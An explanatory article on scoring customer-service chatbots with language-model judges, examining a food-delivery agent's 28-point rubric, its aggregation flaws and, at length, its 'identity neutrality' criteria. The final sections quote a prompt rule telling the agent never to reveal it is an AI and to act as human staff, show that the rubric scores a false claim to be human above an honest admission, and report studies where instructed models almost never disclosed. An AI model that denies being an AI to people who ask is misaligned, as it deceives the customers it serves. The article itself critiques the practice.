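# Scoring customer-service chatbot dialogues with a language-model judge: rubrics for identity neutrality, repetition, focus and style matching

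## What is scored, and for what purpose

In rubric scoring, one language model grades another's chatbot conversations against written criteria. The grading model receives a transcript, a list of questions such as whether the chatbot repeated itself, and a description of what earns 0, 1 or 2 points on each. Companies use the method for customer service, where a chatbot may hold far more conversations than staff could read.

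Service conversations need a judge because they have no answer key. If a customer complains about cold soup, the chatbot might reasonably apologise and ask for a photo, ask when the food arrived, or offer a voucher at once, and it could word each of these in many ways. Older automatic measures count the words that a chatbot's reply shares with one model answer written by a person. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) explains that this fails for dialogue because many different replies are valid, and a good one that departs from the model answer scores badly. *LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen, 2023) tested BLEU, a standard word-overlap measure, on six sets of rated conversations and found an average correlation with human ratings of 0.085, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no relation. A language model that graded the same replies without seeing a model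 answer reached about 0.47.

### The parts of a rubric score

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and traces the rubric to educational measurement. It defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, which a grader can apply one at a time. The survey distinguishes holistic grading, which gives a single overall mark, from analytic rubrics, which score several qualities on graded scales, and atomic rubrics, which break quality into yes-or-no items.

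In an invented example, a customer writes that a soup arrived cold and attaches a photo. The chatbot, here called the agent, apologises and asks for a photo. The customer replies that the photo is already attached and asks for a voucher. The agent apologises in the same words and asks for a photo again.

A second language model, the judge, reads the exchange and applies a rubric. One criterion, meaning one scored question, concerns repetition. It has three levels (0, 1 and 2), each with a level description, which is a line or two on what earns a reply that score. If the description for 0 is "copies an earlier reply", the agent gets 0. Another criterion is whether the reply addresses the customer's latest question. The agent ignored the request for a voucher, so it probably gets 0 there too. A dimension is a group of related criteria, such as these two.

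In many tests, another language model, called the user simulator, plays the customer from a written profile and reports a satisfaction score at the end. Scores can also be used to train the agent. A turn-level reward is a score for a single reply, which the training program uses to make similar replies more or less likely.

### From call-centre scorecards to model judges

Call centres were scoring their human staff on forms like this long before chatbots could hold a conversation. *Automated Quality Monitoring for Call Centers Using Speech and NLP Technologies* (Zweig, Siohan and colleagues, 2006) describes how monitors replayed a random sample of calls, often a fraction of a percent, and answered questions such as whether the agent kept an appropriate tone and whether the problem was resolved. The form at IBM's North American help desk had 31 questions. The researchers' software answered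 21 of them by searching speech-recognition transcripts for set phrases. For example, "thank you for calling" counted as evidence that the agent had used the proper closing script. Other questions, such as whether the agent had asked pertinent questions, required knowledge of the world that the software lacked.

*Your Call May Be Recorded for Automatic Quality-Control* (Park, 2008) describes the usual way to score calls. Each yes-or-no question is worth some number of points, and the company compares the total with its own threshold. Park trained a separate classifier for each question on 310 calls to a car company. The system then sorted 77 further calls into good and bad with 72.7% accuracy. Human monitors had rated 70% of the training calls good, so a program that always guessed "good" might have done nearly as well.

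Dialogue researchers started instead with what users liked. *PARADISE* (1997), a framework by Walker and colleagues for spoken dialogue systems, estimated user satisfaction from task success and dialogue costs. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), only task success and the number of repetitions proved significant. Later studies had people rate many qualities separately. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) had crowdworkers chat with a bot for six turns and then judge it on eight aspects, including avoiding repetition, listening and humanness. Mehri and Eskenazi's raters judged 124 conversations using a list of eighteen qualities, nearly all of which allowed the answers No, Somewhat and Yes, equivalent to a 0, 1, 2 scale.

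In 2023 language models took over the grading. Lin and Chen used a single prompt to get a model's scores for appropriateness, content, grammar and relevance. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave the practice its usual name and reported its best-known result, that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. That figure does not carry over to rubrics, because choosing between two answers is a different task from choosing a level on fourteen criteria.

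By 2026 the method was in routine production use. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) describes five support agents at Nubank, a digital bank. New versions of these agents must score well with model judges before they reach live customers, and the team trusts a judge's scores only if the judge meets a minimum level of agreement with humans.

### The food-delivery agent and its 28 points

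*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) prints its scoring prompts in full, which makes the work unusually easy to examine. The researchers work at Meituan, the Chinese delivery company, and their agent handles complaints about food that came late, damaged, incomplete or wrong. At each turn it writes some reasoning that the customer does not see, a reply, and an action, which is either to keep chatting or to issue a voucher. A voucher is the only compensation it can give, since it cannot refund money or resend the meal. It can issue at most one per conversation, and the researchers wanted vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations. Much of the agent's work is therefore to calm customers who want refunds it cannot give.

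The model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customers in the tests. The researchers used real service records to build each customer's profile, which covered how cooperative the customer was and what he or she wanted. Some insisted on a full refund, while others mainly wanted to be heard. In one published conversation, a customer with a cold chocolate pudding turns down any replacement and just wants the restaurant to be told. The researchers ran the tests three times with a sample of 80 simulated customers, in an easier and a harder mix. After each conversation, the simulator gave a satisfaction score from 1 to 5, and a judge read the whole dialogue and produced two more totals. One, the communication score, comes from the 28-point rubric, which has seven dimensions with two criteria each.

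| Dimension | Criterion | What earns 2 points | What earns 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity neutrality | Identity declaration avoidance | No mention or hint of AI or machines | A statement or hint that the service is automated |
| | Alternative expression capability | Natural phrases in place of any description of identity | Frequent contradictions about identity |
| Dialogue quality | Content novelty | No structure, sentence pattern or information in common with earlier replies | Heavy repetition, such as a copied reply |
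| | Question focus | An answer to the latest question alone, without irrelevant history | A reply unrelated to the latest question |
| Language adaptability | Language style matching | A complete match with the customer's style | A severe clash of styles |
| | Technical complexity adaptation | Depth in line with the complexity of the question | Depth wholly out of line with the customer's needs |
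| Content quality | Content substantiveness | Specific information, steps or resources | An empty reply |
| | Promise boundary control | A clear account of what the agent can do | Over-promising |
| Communication effectiveness | Conciseness | Complete information, no redundancy | A long reply that repeats information |
| | Sincerity | A natural, warm tone without forced positivity | Mechanical apologies or false promises |
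| Natural fluency | Sentence pattern diversity | A mix of questions, statements and lists | The same sentence pattern over and over |
| | Transition naturalness | Smooth logical connections | Confused logic, or awkward or mechanical replies |
| Context adaptability | Question complexity adaptation | Explanation as deep as the question is complex | No regard for the question's complexity |
| | User knowledge level adaptation | Terms that suit what the customer knows | Terms that badly mismatch what the customer knows |

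One point is for something in between. All criteria have equal weight, whereas the sales rubric in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) has seven dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5 and weighted between 5% and 20%.

Some of the fourteen criteria overlap. Technical complexity adaptation and question complexity adaptation are nearly the same. A false promise can lose points under both promise boundary control and sincerity, and a copied reply can lose them under three or four criteria. More strikingly, the 28-point rubric has no criterion for whether the customer's problem was resolved, a question the call-centre monitors of 2006 had to answer. An agent could earn full marks for a courteous, varied and well-pitched conversation that didn't help the customer.

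The second total, the logic score, comes from a companion rubric worth 12 points, and resolution is missing there as well. Six of the points are for reading the customer: judging mood and willingness to cooperate, finding out what the complaint is without needless questions, and changing approach to suit. Five single points are for business rules:

- following the steps in order, from the reason for the complaint through information and responsibility to a decision;
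- giving no false information and promising no refund or later contact;
- refusing to hand out vouchers under pressure when there is no evidence;
- keeping reasoning, reply and action consistent with one another;
- noticing when the customer wants to end the conversation.

The last point is for recognising problems outside food-delivery complaints, such as a software fault. A dialogue without such a problem gets the point automatically. In the survey's terms, the communication rubric is entirely analytic, while half of the logic rubric's points come from yes-or-no items, which are closer to atomic.

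### Separate rubrics for testing and training

Both of these rubrics are for evaluation. The judge applies them to finished dialogues, and the totals are used to compare the trained agent with other models. For training, Gao and colleagues wrote a different rubric, which scores each reply 0, 0.5 or 1 on a handful of principles and supplies the turn-level reward. The training and evaluation rubrics are easy to confuse because both cover repetition, brevity and false promises, and both rely on a language model to grade. But the agent never trained on the communication score itself, so a high total out of 28 does not simply measure how well the agent learned its training target. Because the rubrics overlap, though, the score is not a fully independent test.

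Gao and colleagues describe the evaluation judge only as a "specialized evaluator model", although they name the model that played the test customers and the one that graded replies in training (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct). Without the judge's name, nobody outside the team can rerun the scoring exactly or tell whether the judge came from the same family as one of the agents it graded, which included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several Qwen models. This limits how readers can interpret the totals, because the known biases of judges listed by Gupta and colleagues include a tendency to favour a model's own output.

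The other, more serious gap is that the paper does not compare the judge's scores with human ratings. Such checks are not rare or very large. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tests the values that agents act on. Three psychologists scored 100 of its agent runs using the judge's rubrics and 0-to-2 scale, and the model matched the human score exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.87 on dialogue quality between its judge and human experts who rescored 200 customer-service items. The Meituan researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that model judges may prefer certain styles of language and depart from human intuition. They raise this only about the training reward, but the same doubt applies to the 28 points.

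## From a transcript to a total out of 28

A program sends the judge a prompt, the judge writes an answer, and the program extracts the scores and adds them up to get the communication score. Each step involves choices that can change the total, and Gao and colleagues describe only some of theirs.

### From the prompt to fourteen numbers

The prompt contains the whole dialogue and the rubric, which Gao and colleagues print in seven blocks, one for each dimension. Each block states a general requirement and then two criteria, such as 2.1 and 2.2 for dialogue quality. Most level descriptions include an example. Under promise boundary control (4.2), the example for a score of 0 is "I guarantee to solve your problem", and the example for 1 is the vaguer "May require further processing".

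The researchers do not say whether the judge sees the reasoning that the agent hides from the customer. The judge needs it to score logic, because one point of that score depends on whether the reasoning and the reply agree. It would be better to leave the reasoning out when scoring communication, since a hidden note such as "the user is frustrated" could make a flat reply seem more considerate than it looked to the customer.

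They also leave open whether the judge gets all seven blocks at once, which affects how much one score influences another. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric scoring, sends a separate request for each criterion, whereas *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) gives its judge all the criteria in one request.

The judge must return at least a number for each criterion. Many setups also require a reason, which in *Autorubric* is a sentence or two citing evidence. A reason helps a person check a surprising score, although *Autorubric* warns that models make up such explanations after the fact. A quotation from the dialogue is easier to verify, because anyone can search the transcript for it. Gao and colleagues' prompt for rating how cooperative real customers had been requires a score, a reason and an excerpt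 in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that software can read, but the communication prompts they print specify no output format.

With JSON, one entry might look like this: `{"criterion": "2.1", "score": 0, "reason": "Repeats the request for a photo word for word"}`. The program extracts the 0, a step known as parsing. Parsing fails if the judge skips a criterion or writes "between 1 and 2". In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program could parse 95% of a small model's written verdicts. The larger GPT-4o had no failures on 3,000 answers. The benchmark *GIM* (2026) forces its judges' output into a fixed structure and repeats a failed request up to three times. Gao and colleagues do not say how they handled missing scores. If a program counted a missing score as 0, a formatting error by the judge would lower the agent's total as much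 as a serious fault by the agent.

The program then adds the fourteen numbers. Gao and colleagues call the result a cumulative score and mention no weights, so it is presumably an unweighted sum. For their published food-delivery conversations, they give this total, such as 22 out of 28, without the fourteen scores, so a reader cannot tell which criteria that agent lost six points on.

### What a plain sum assumes

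A plain sum treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, which is doubtful for promise boundary control. An agent drops from 2 to 1 by being a little vague, and from 1 to 0 by promising something the company will not deliver. When scores are averaged to compare agents, an agent that is slightly vague in every conversation gets a 1 on this criterion, the same as an agent that is perfectly clear in half its conversations and makes false guarantees in the other half.

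Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, make the same assumption about ratings from 1 to 4 and acknowledge that it is not always appropriate. It fails for their question about the length of a conversation, where 1 meant too many exchanges, 2 too few and 3 about right. An average of 2 could therefore mean that every conversation was too short, or that some were too long and others about right.

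Adding up the scores also lets points on one criterion make up for a failure on another. In the first of two invented conversations about a cold soup, the agent matches the customer's casual tone, varies its sentences and writes, "I guarantee you'll have a full refund tonight." The agent has no power to give refunds, so the judge gives it 0 for both promise boundary control and sincerity. With 2 points on each of the other twelve criteria, it still totals 24.

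In the other conversation, the agent explains that it cannot refund money, looks at the photo and issues a voucher, all in stiff, formulaic prose. The judge takes off one point each for content novelty, style matching, sentence pattern diversity and transition naturalness, which leaves 24. The two conversations get the same total, although this customer has a voucher and the first is waiting for money that will never arrive. The companion logic rubric has an item on refund promises, but it is worth only one point out of 12.

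### Overlap and hidden weights

Nominally, all fourteen criteria matter equally. In practice a fault matters more if it can lose points in several places.

| Fault | Criteria that cover it | Most it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Content novelty (2.1), conciseness (5.1), sentence pattern diversity (6.1) | 6 points |
| Overlong replies to simple questions | Technical complexity adaptation (3.2), conciseness (5.1), question complexity adaptation (7.1) | 6 points |
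| A false promise | Promise boundary control (4.2), sincerity (5.2) | 4 points |
| A tone that clashes with the customer's | Language style matching (3.1) | 2 points |

Repetition can thus lose a chatbot three times as many points as a clash of tone, and more than a false promise. If the repeated reply is a stock apology, the loss can reach 10 points, because the descriptions for 0 under sincerity and transition naturalness include mechanical apologies and mechanical replies. Gao and colleagues give no reason for these proportions, which look like a by-product of how they divided the criteria. The examples also conflict, since a lengthy answer to a simple question illustrates a score of 1 under criterion 3.2 but 0 under 7.1. A judge that followed them literally would deduct 5 points for an overlong reply instead of 6.

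These amounts are large compared with the differences between agents. In the harder of the two customer mixes, the ten agents' average communication scores ranged from 22.50 to 27.43, a spread of less than 5 points. An agent that repeated itself badly in every conversation could fall from the top of that range to below the bottom for that reason alone.

Overlap also gives a property more influence on rankings than the maximum loss suggests. Suppose that scores on three criteria each have variance σ² across dialogues. Together they add 3σ² to the variance of the total if the criteria measure unrelated things, but 9σ² if they measure the same thing and always receive the same score.

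*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which overlapping criteria lead to the wrong winner. One answer explained both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours. A less informative answer scored higher because it made a recommendation that satisfied three overlapping criteria.

Some overlap between criteria may be acceptable. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), models in several roles each propose criteria for the same task. The researchers delete exact duplicates but keep similar criteria, reasoning that anything several roles ask for is probably important. That argument is weaker for a rubric from a single team because it relies on separate proposals. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) aims to avoid redundancy because correlated criteria can distort the total.

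Criteria would carry hidden weights even if no two of them overlapped. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal weights do not produce equal contributions. A criterion's contribution depends on the gap between the judge's average score for replies that satisfy it and the average score for replies that do not. If a judge gives nearly every reply 2 for adapting to the customer's knowledge but uses the whole scale for content novelty, novelty will affect the ranking much more.

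Stretching or shrinking each criterion's scores to make the gaps equal usually worsened the results when Fan and colleagues tried it, even though they had the correct answers to work from. On one dataset, the total ranked every answer correctly in 70.3% of groups, down from 75.3% before the adjustment. This is partly because a small gap can mean the judge barely separates good replies from bad ones on that criterion, and stretching the scores also magnifies the judge's errors.

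### Criteria that do not apply and replies that differ

The 28-point rubric has no "does not apply" option. A complaint about cold soup involves no technical question and gives the agent little chance to use terms the customer might not know, but the judge must still give it 0, 1 or 2 for technical complexity adaptation and for user knowledge level adaptation.

Suppose an agent earns 18 of the 24 points on the other twelve criteria. If the judge gives full marks on the remaining two because nothing went wrong, the total is 22. If it gives 0 on both because it detected no adaptation, the total is 18. Leaving the two criteria out and rescaling the rest to 28 would give 21. Judges probably give full marks more often, which adds four unearned points to every agent's total and makes agents look both better and more alike.

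Other rubrics have explicit rules for this. In *Autorubric*, the judge can answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the user decides in advance whether to skip that criterion, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as failed. Hashemi and colleagues did not ask the judge about citations when a conversation contained no references. Singh, Bhadouria and colleagues (2026) go further in *Structured & Tiered Agentic Response Evaluation (STARe)*, which covers eBay's shopping assistant. A model first sorts the customer's message into one of roughly twenty types, each with its own list of what a good answer should contain. A question about a late order calls for empathy and a next step, while small talk needs only a brief, natural reply. Under eBay's earlier rubric, which had a single 1-to-5 score for resolving the customer's need, a friendly answer to "hey there!" could score badly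 because it completed no task.

The other gap is that the 28-point rubric has no general rule for scoring dialogues in which some replies are better than others. Most of its level descriptions fit a single reply, such as "Response is unrelated to the user's latest question", but the judge gives one score for the whole dialogue. The complaint about the cold pudding, for example, contains six replies. If five answer the customer and one is off topic, the score for question focus would be 0 based on the worst reply, about 1.7 based on the average, and might be 2 based on the last reply. A few descriptions contain words like "occasionally" or "frequent", but a judge may well use different rules for different criteria.

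The choice matters most for difficult customers, whose conversations tend to be longer. Suppose each reply independently has a 5% chance of containing a serious slip. If the worst reply sets the score, a dialogue with two replies has about a 10% chance of scoring 0, and one with ten replies has about a 40% chance, even though the agent is equally careful in both.

More precise wording would settle this. For conciseness, for example, Hashemi and colleagues asked whether replies could have been shorter in all cases, more than half, half or fewer, or none. Another solution is to score replies one at a time, as Singh and colleagues do, and state how the separate scores combine.

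### Weights and gates

A designer who thinks that promises matter more than sentence patterns can give them more weight. Rao and Callison-Burch use the formula

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (sum of the positive weights),

where each v is the result on one criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each w is its weight. A criterion for something undesirable, such as a false promise, can have a negative weight, so that it subtracts from the score. The software keeps the result between 0 and 1.

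Good weights are hard to set. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared experts' weights with a five-person panel's view of how necessary each criterion was. The average rank correlation over 48 rubrics was only 0.195. It was negative for ten of them, meaning that the experts had tended to give more weight to criteria the panel considered less necessary. Weights could also reflect how well a judge can score each criterion. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) notes that tone is harder to judge reliably than length or format. Sales results are another possible basis for the weights.

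Better weights may not change much. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and varied only how the verdicts were combined. The unweighted version was the most accurate with one judge, and a weighting scheme improved accuracy by just 0.27 percentage points with another. The researchers conclude that the design of the criteria matters more. For the 28-point rubric, this suggests merging the two complexity criteria before fine-tuning any weights.

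Moderate weights also can't stop an agent from offsetting a serious failure with points from other criteria. In the 28-point rubric, the thirteen criteria other than promise boundary control are worth 26 points. To ensure that a dialogue with a false promise always scored below one with full marks for its promises, a designer would have to give that criterion a weight of more than 13, which would leave the other criteria with little effect on the total.

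At that point a gate is simpler, meaning a pass-or-fail check that no other score can offset. In the eBay system of Singh and colleagues, a judge first checks for critical faults, including invented facts, policy violations, misunderstanding the customer and losing track of the conversation. Any one of these makes the reply Bad. Otherwise, a judge rates the reply's substance as Bad, Acceptable or Excellent. Only Excellent replies are then checked for tone, structure and similar qualities, and a fault there lowers the label to Acceptable. A rule like this would separate the two soup conversations. The false refund promise would make one agent's reply Bad, while stiff prose alone could lower the other's only to Acceptable.

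Gates make a judge's mistakes more serious. If each of four gates wrongly fails 3% of good replies, and the errors are independent, about 11% of good replies end up labelled Bad. Gates therefore suit faults that a judge can recognise reliably. Singh and colleagues report high agreement for their critical checks. On invented facts, four human raters reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, and 0.92 with the model included. For the substance of replies, agreement was 0.61 both with and without the model. If the figures that include the model pool all five raters, as their label suggests, they somewhat overstate the model's agreement with the humans, because six of the ten pairs of raters are pairs of humans.

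### Learning the combination from human ratings

Hashemi and colleagues at Microsoft use human ratings to decide how to combine a judge's answers, instead of choosing weights or gates themselves. Their rubric has eight specific questions, on topics such as naturalness, citations, redundancy and conciseness, and a ninth on overall satisfaction from 1 to 4. The judge, GPT-3.5, answers each question separately with a single digit. The researchers record the probability the model gives to every possible digit, which provides more information than the digit alone by showing, for example, when a 3 was almost as likely as a 2.

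A small neural network takes the probabilities for all nine questions and predicts how a particular person would rate the conversation. Some of its parameters are shared by all raters and others are specific to each rater, because people use the scale differently and care about different things. The network first learns to predict people's answers to all nine questions, then is trained further with a focus on predicting satisfaction. Unlike a plain sum, it can account for criteria that matter only in combination or that carry the same information.

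The training data were 741 ratings of 250 artificial conversations about Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. For the test, 13 of the original 24 raters held 223 real conversations with chatbots and rated them.

| Method of predicting satisfaction | Typical error (points on the 1–4 scale) | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The average training rating, every time | 0.82 | none |
| The judge's own answer on satisfaction | 0.901 | 0.143 |
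| The same answer, adjusted to each rater | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| All nine answers, combined by the network | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| The network with the rater's own answers to the eight specific questions added | 0.289 | 0.717 |

When asked directly how satisfied the user would be, the judge did worse than a constant guess. Most of the improvement came from the eight specific questions, which supports the basic idea of a rubric. The table's last row shows that the network could predict people's satisfaction fairly well from their own answers to those questions, so the judge's answers were a bigger problem than the method of combining them. The judge was poor at detecting repetition, and its answers on redundancy had a correlation of just 0.03 with the human ones. Unsurprisingly, dropping the redundancy question left the predictions almost unchanged, but that does not mean users tolerate repetition.

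The errors and correlations in the table are hard to reconcile. If a constant guess is off by 0.82, predictions with a correlation of 0.35 should be off by at least 0.75 or so, provided that both figures cover the same pooled ratings. An error of 0.422 would require a much higher correlation. Both figures could be right if, for example, the researchers calculated the correlations separately for each rater. The network clearly beat the judge's direct answer on both measures, but the discrepancy leaves some doubt about Hashemi and colleagues' claim that the network explains about three quarters of the variation in ratings.

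The method could be applied to the 28-point rubric. The tests by Gao and colleagues produced plenty of dialogues for people to rate, and Hashemi and colleagues got reasonably good predictions with only a fifth of their training data. The resulting score would be harder to interpret than a sum, and it might not carry over to another service, since Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on a single subject area. They also warn that the learned relationship may no longer hold once developers design chatbots to score well on it.

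## Identity neutrality: rewarding an agent for not revealing that it is an AI

The first two criteria of the 28-point rubric cover what Gao and colleagues call identity neutrality. They want replies not to reveal that the agent is an AI, so that customers have no doubts about the source of the service. "Neutrality" here means concealment rather than taking no position, since a reply loses points for revealing the AI but none for seeming to come from a person.

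| Points | Identity declaration avoidance (1.1) | Alternative expression capability (1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No words such as "AI" or "machine", and no hint of identity | Natural phrases instead of a description of identity, such as "We can solve this together" |
| 1 | Occasional ambiguous words, such as "system" or "platform" | Some reliance on identity words, but no obvious contradictions |
| 0 | A direct mention of being an AI, or an implication that the service is mechanical | Frequent contradictions, such as "I understand" alongside "As an AI, I cannot..." |

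The agent's own instructions match these criteria. Its prompt gives it the role of a senior customer service representative and includes the rule "Never reveal I am an AI. Act purely as a human staff member." Another rule bans "robot speak", with "As an AI..." and "I understand your query" as examples. (The second example sits oddly with the rubric, where "I understand your needs" illustrates a reply worth 2 points.)

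The same list of rules also prohibits the agent from fabricating facts. This becomes a problem only when a customer asks whether the agent is a person, because the agent must then reveal that it is an AI, make something up or dodge the question. The list doesn't specify whether honesty or concealment takes priority.

### Five ways to handle the subject

Suppose the customer with the cold soup asks, "Are you a robot?" The question-focus criterion (2.2) also applies here, because it rewards answering the customer's latest question. The table shows the scores under a literal reading of the level descriptions, assuming that the rest of the dialogue is faultless and that the judge bases each score on the worst reply.

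| What happens | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Total out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer never asks, and the agent never raises the subject | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| The customer never asks, and the agent says "The platform doesn't allow card refunds" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| The agent answers "No, I'm a real person" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| The agent answers "Let's get your soup sorted out first" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
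| The agent answers "Yes, I'm an AI assistant" | 0 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 to 4 |

If the customer asks whether the agent is an AI, a false answer scores highest and a truthful one scores lowest, or at best ties with an evasion. A false claim to be human serves the dimension's stated purpose of hiding the AI well, although a judge could count "I'm a real person" as a hint about identity, which the description for 2 points rules out. None of the fourteen criteria calls for deducting points for this lie, though a judge might do so out of a general bias against dishonesty. The closest criterion is sincerity, where the description for 0 points mentions mechanical apologies and false promises but not false statements about who is speaking.

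An agent that truthfully says it is an AI loses 2 points under criterion 1.1. Its score under 1.2 depends on the judge. A lenient judge could decide that one honest sentence contradicts nothing and give 2. A judge who thinks the reply relies on an identity word could give 1. A strict judge could give 0 if the agent also writes "I understand", because that is the rubric's own example of a contradiction. The agent therefore loses 2 to 4 of the 28 points for one true sentence. In the harder customer mix, the averages of all ten agents were within 5 points of each other, so an honest agent could fall far down the ranking if its customers often asked whether it was an AI.

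Human staff at a delivery company routinely say "the platform" and "the system", which are among the words that earn only 1 point, so a person doing this job would lose a point for sounding like a machine. Gao and colleagues also call the company "the platform" in their training rubric. The word list could also penalise an agent for discussing a restaurant's broken coffee machine.

The companion logic rubric offers some protection against false claims to be human, because one of its 12 points rules out "false information" and "misleading descriptions". But all the examples concern matters such as refunds, redelivery and later contact, so a judge may not apply the rule to identity. Even if it does, an agent that claims to be human loses one point on the logic score, while an agent that says it is an AI loses at least two on the communication score. The principles used in training don't mention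 identity.

### The commercial case for concealment

Some evidence suggests that companies sell more when their chatbots don't disclose that they are AI. In the best-known experiment, *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 people to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The calls were highly structured, and the people were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed what it was before the conversation, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%.

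Together, these figures imply that a disclosed chatbot sells slightly less than an inexperienced worker. For every 100 sales the undisclosed chatbot made, an inexperienced worker would make about 25 and the disclosed chatbot about 20.

Luo and colleagues found that the drop persisted after they accounted for hang-ups and non-response. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it, had much shorter calls, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The researchers attribute this to prejudice against machines, because undisclosed chatbots were clearly competent at the job.

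This is strong evidence about unsolicited sales calls, but complaints are different. A customer complaining about cold soup started the conversation, has already paid and wants something from the company, so ending the chat early means giving up the chance of a voucher. A complaints department also isn't directly trying to make a sale. Most importantly for criterion 1.1, the 79.7% figure comes from chatbots that said they were chatbots at the start, so it is a reason not to volunteer that information, but it doesn't show what a company gains by giving a false answer to someone who asks.

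Luo and colleagues also found that the effect was smaller when disclosure came later in the call and when customers had earlier experience with AI. Many more people have such experience now than in 2019, so the effect may have shrunk.

A later field experiment found a much smaller loss. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) studied 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform where a voice chatbot helps to dispatch freight. Disclosure reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11%. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the change to growing familiarity with AI. Responding to a call about freight is a smaller commitment than buying a financial product, and the driver may get paid work out of it. Still, the result makes it hard to treat an 80% loss as the typical effect of disclosure.

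Other research mostly supports this. Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt studied how chatbot disclosure affects whether service customers stay with a company. They started from earlier findings of negative reactions and looked for ways to prevent the harm. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) describes the earlier literature as mixed, with some studies finding that disclosure harmed ratings of the conversation and others that it increased trust.

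Advice on when to disclose also conflicts. A Portuguese policy brief, *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), attributes the negative effect of disclosure to "speciesism", a preference for humans over machines. To protect customers' trust and intention to buy, it recommends disclosing before the conversation and making the chatbot sociable through emojis, humour and personalisation. Luo and colleagues, however, got better sales by disclosing late. Late disclosure may work partly because the customer has already heard the sales pitch from what seemed to be a person, which is also the main objection to it.

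### How people react to the answer

A better test of the two criteria compares possible answers to the question itself. Gros and colleagues did this in 2021, when few chatbots could hold a fluent conversation. They showed people short exchanges in which a human asked some version of "are you a robot?" and a chatbot replied. Excluding careless raters, 96 people rated each reply from 1 to 7.

| Reply | Appropriate | Trustworthy | Friendly |
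|---|---|---|---|
| "I am human." | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| "Sorry, I don't know." | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| A whimsical comparison of itself to the aurora borealis | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| "I am a chatbot." | 6.3 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| The same admission, followed by a sentence on the chatbot's purpose | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

This is almost the reverse of the 28-point rubric's order. The plain truthful reply scored about 3.5 points higher than the false claim for both appropriateness and trustworthiness. Adding a few words about the chatbot's purpose also made the truthful reply seem friendlier.

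One weakness of the study is that the exchanges labelled the second speaker as a chatbot, so every rater could see that "I am human" was false. A customer who believes the claim has no reason to mark it down. The low ratings therefore show how people react to a claim they know is false, and a company confident of never being caught could ignore them. The low ratings for evasion are harder to dismiss, because customers can tell that their question has gone unanswered even if they don't know they are talking to a chatbot.

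Consumers also say they want disclosure. Gomez (2026), in *AI Disclosure in Customer Service*, reports a survey by the communications company Twilio of 7,652 consumers in 18 markets, in which 76% wanted an AI agent to identify itself at the start. In the same research, 81% of brands said their AI does this immediately, but only 22% of consumers said so. Gomez works for Aissist, a company that sells customer-service agents. Survey answers can also differ from what people do on a sales call, and the people in Luo and colleagues' experiment might well have said they wanted to know if they were talking to an AI.

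### What models do when a prompt tells them to hide

Instructing a model to conceal that it is an AI is very effective. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked six models whether they were human or AI. They used 20 phrasings of the question, 35 system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives a model) and ten repetitions, for a total of 7,000 text exchanges per model. GPT-4o sorted the answers into explicit disclosure, ambiguous response and non-disclosure, which covers claims to be human and denials of being an AI.

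With an ordinary prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. Giving the model a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, brought the rate below 50% for most of them, even though the prompt contained nothing about hiding that they were AI. With an added instruction not to say it was an AI under any circumstance, every model disclosed in fewer than 1.5% of text exchanges. When the researchers put an instruction to always disclose when asked at the start of the prompts that demanded concealment, the rate stayed below 25%.

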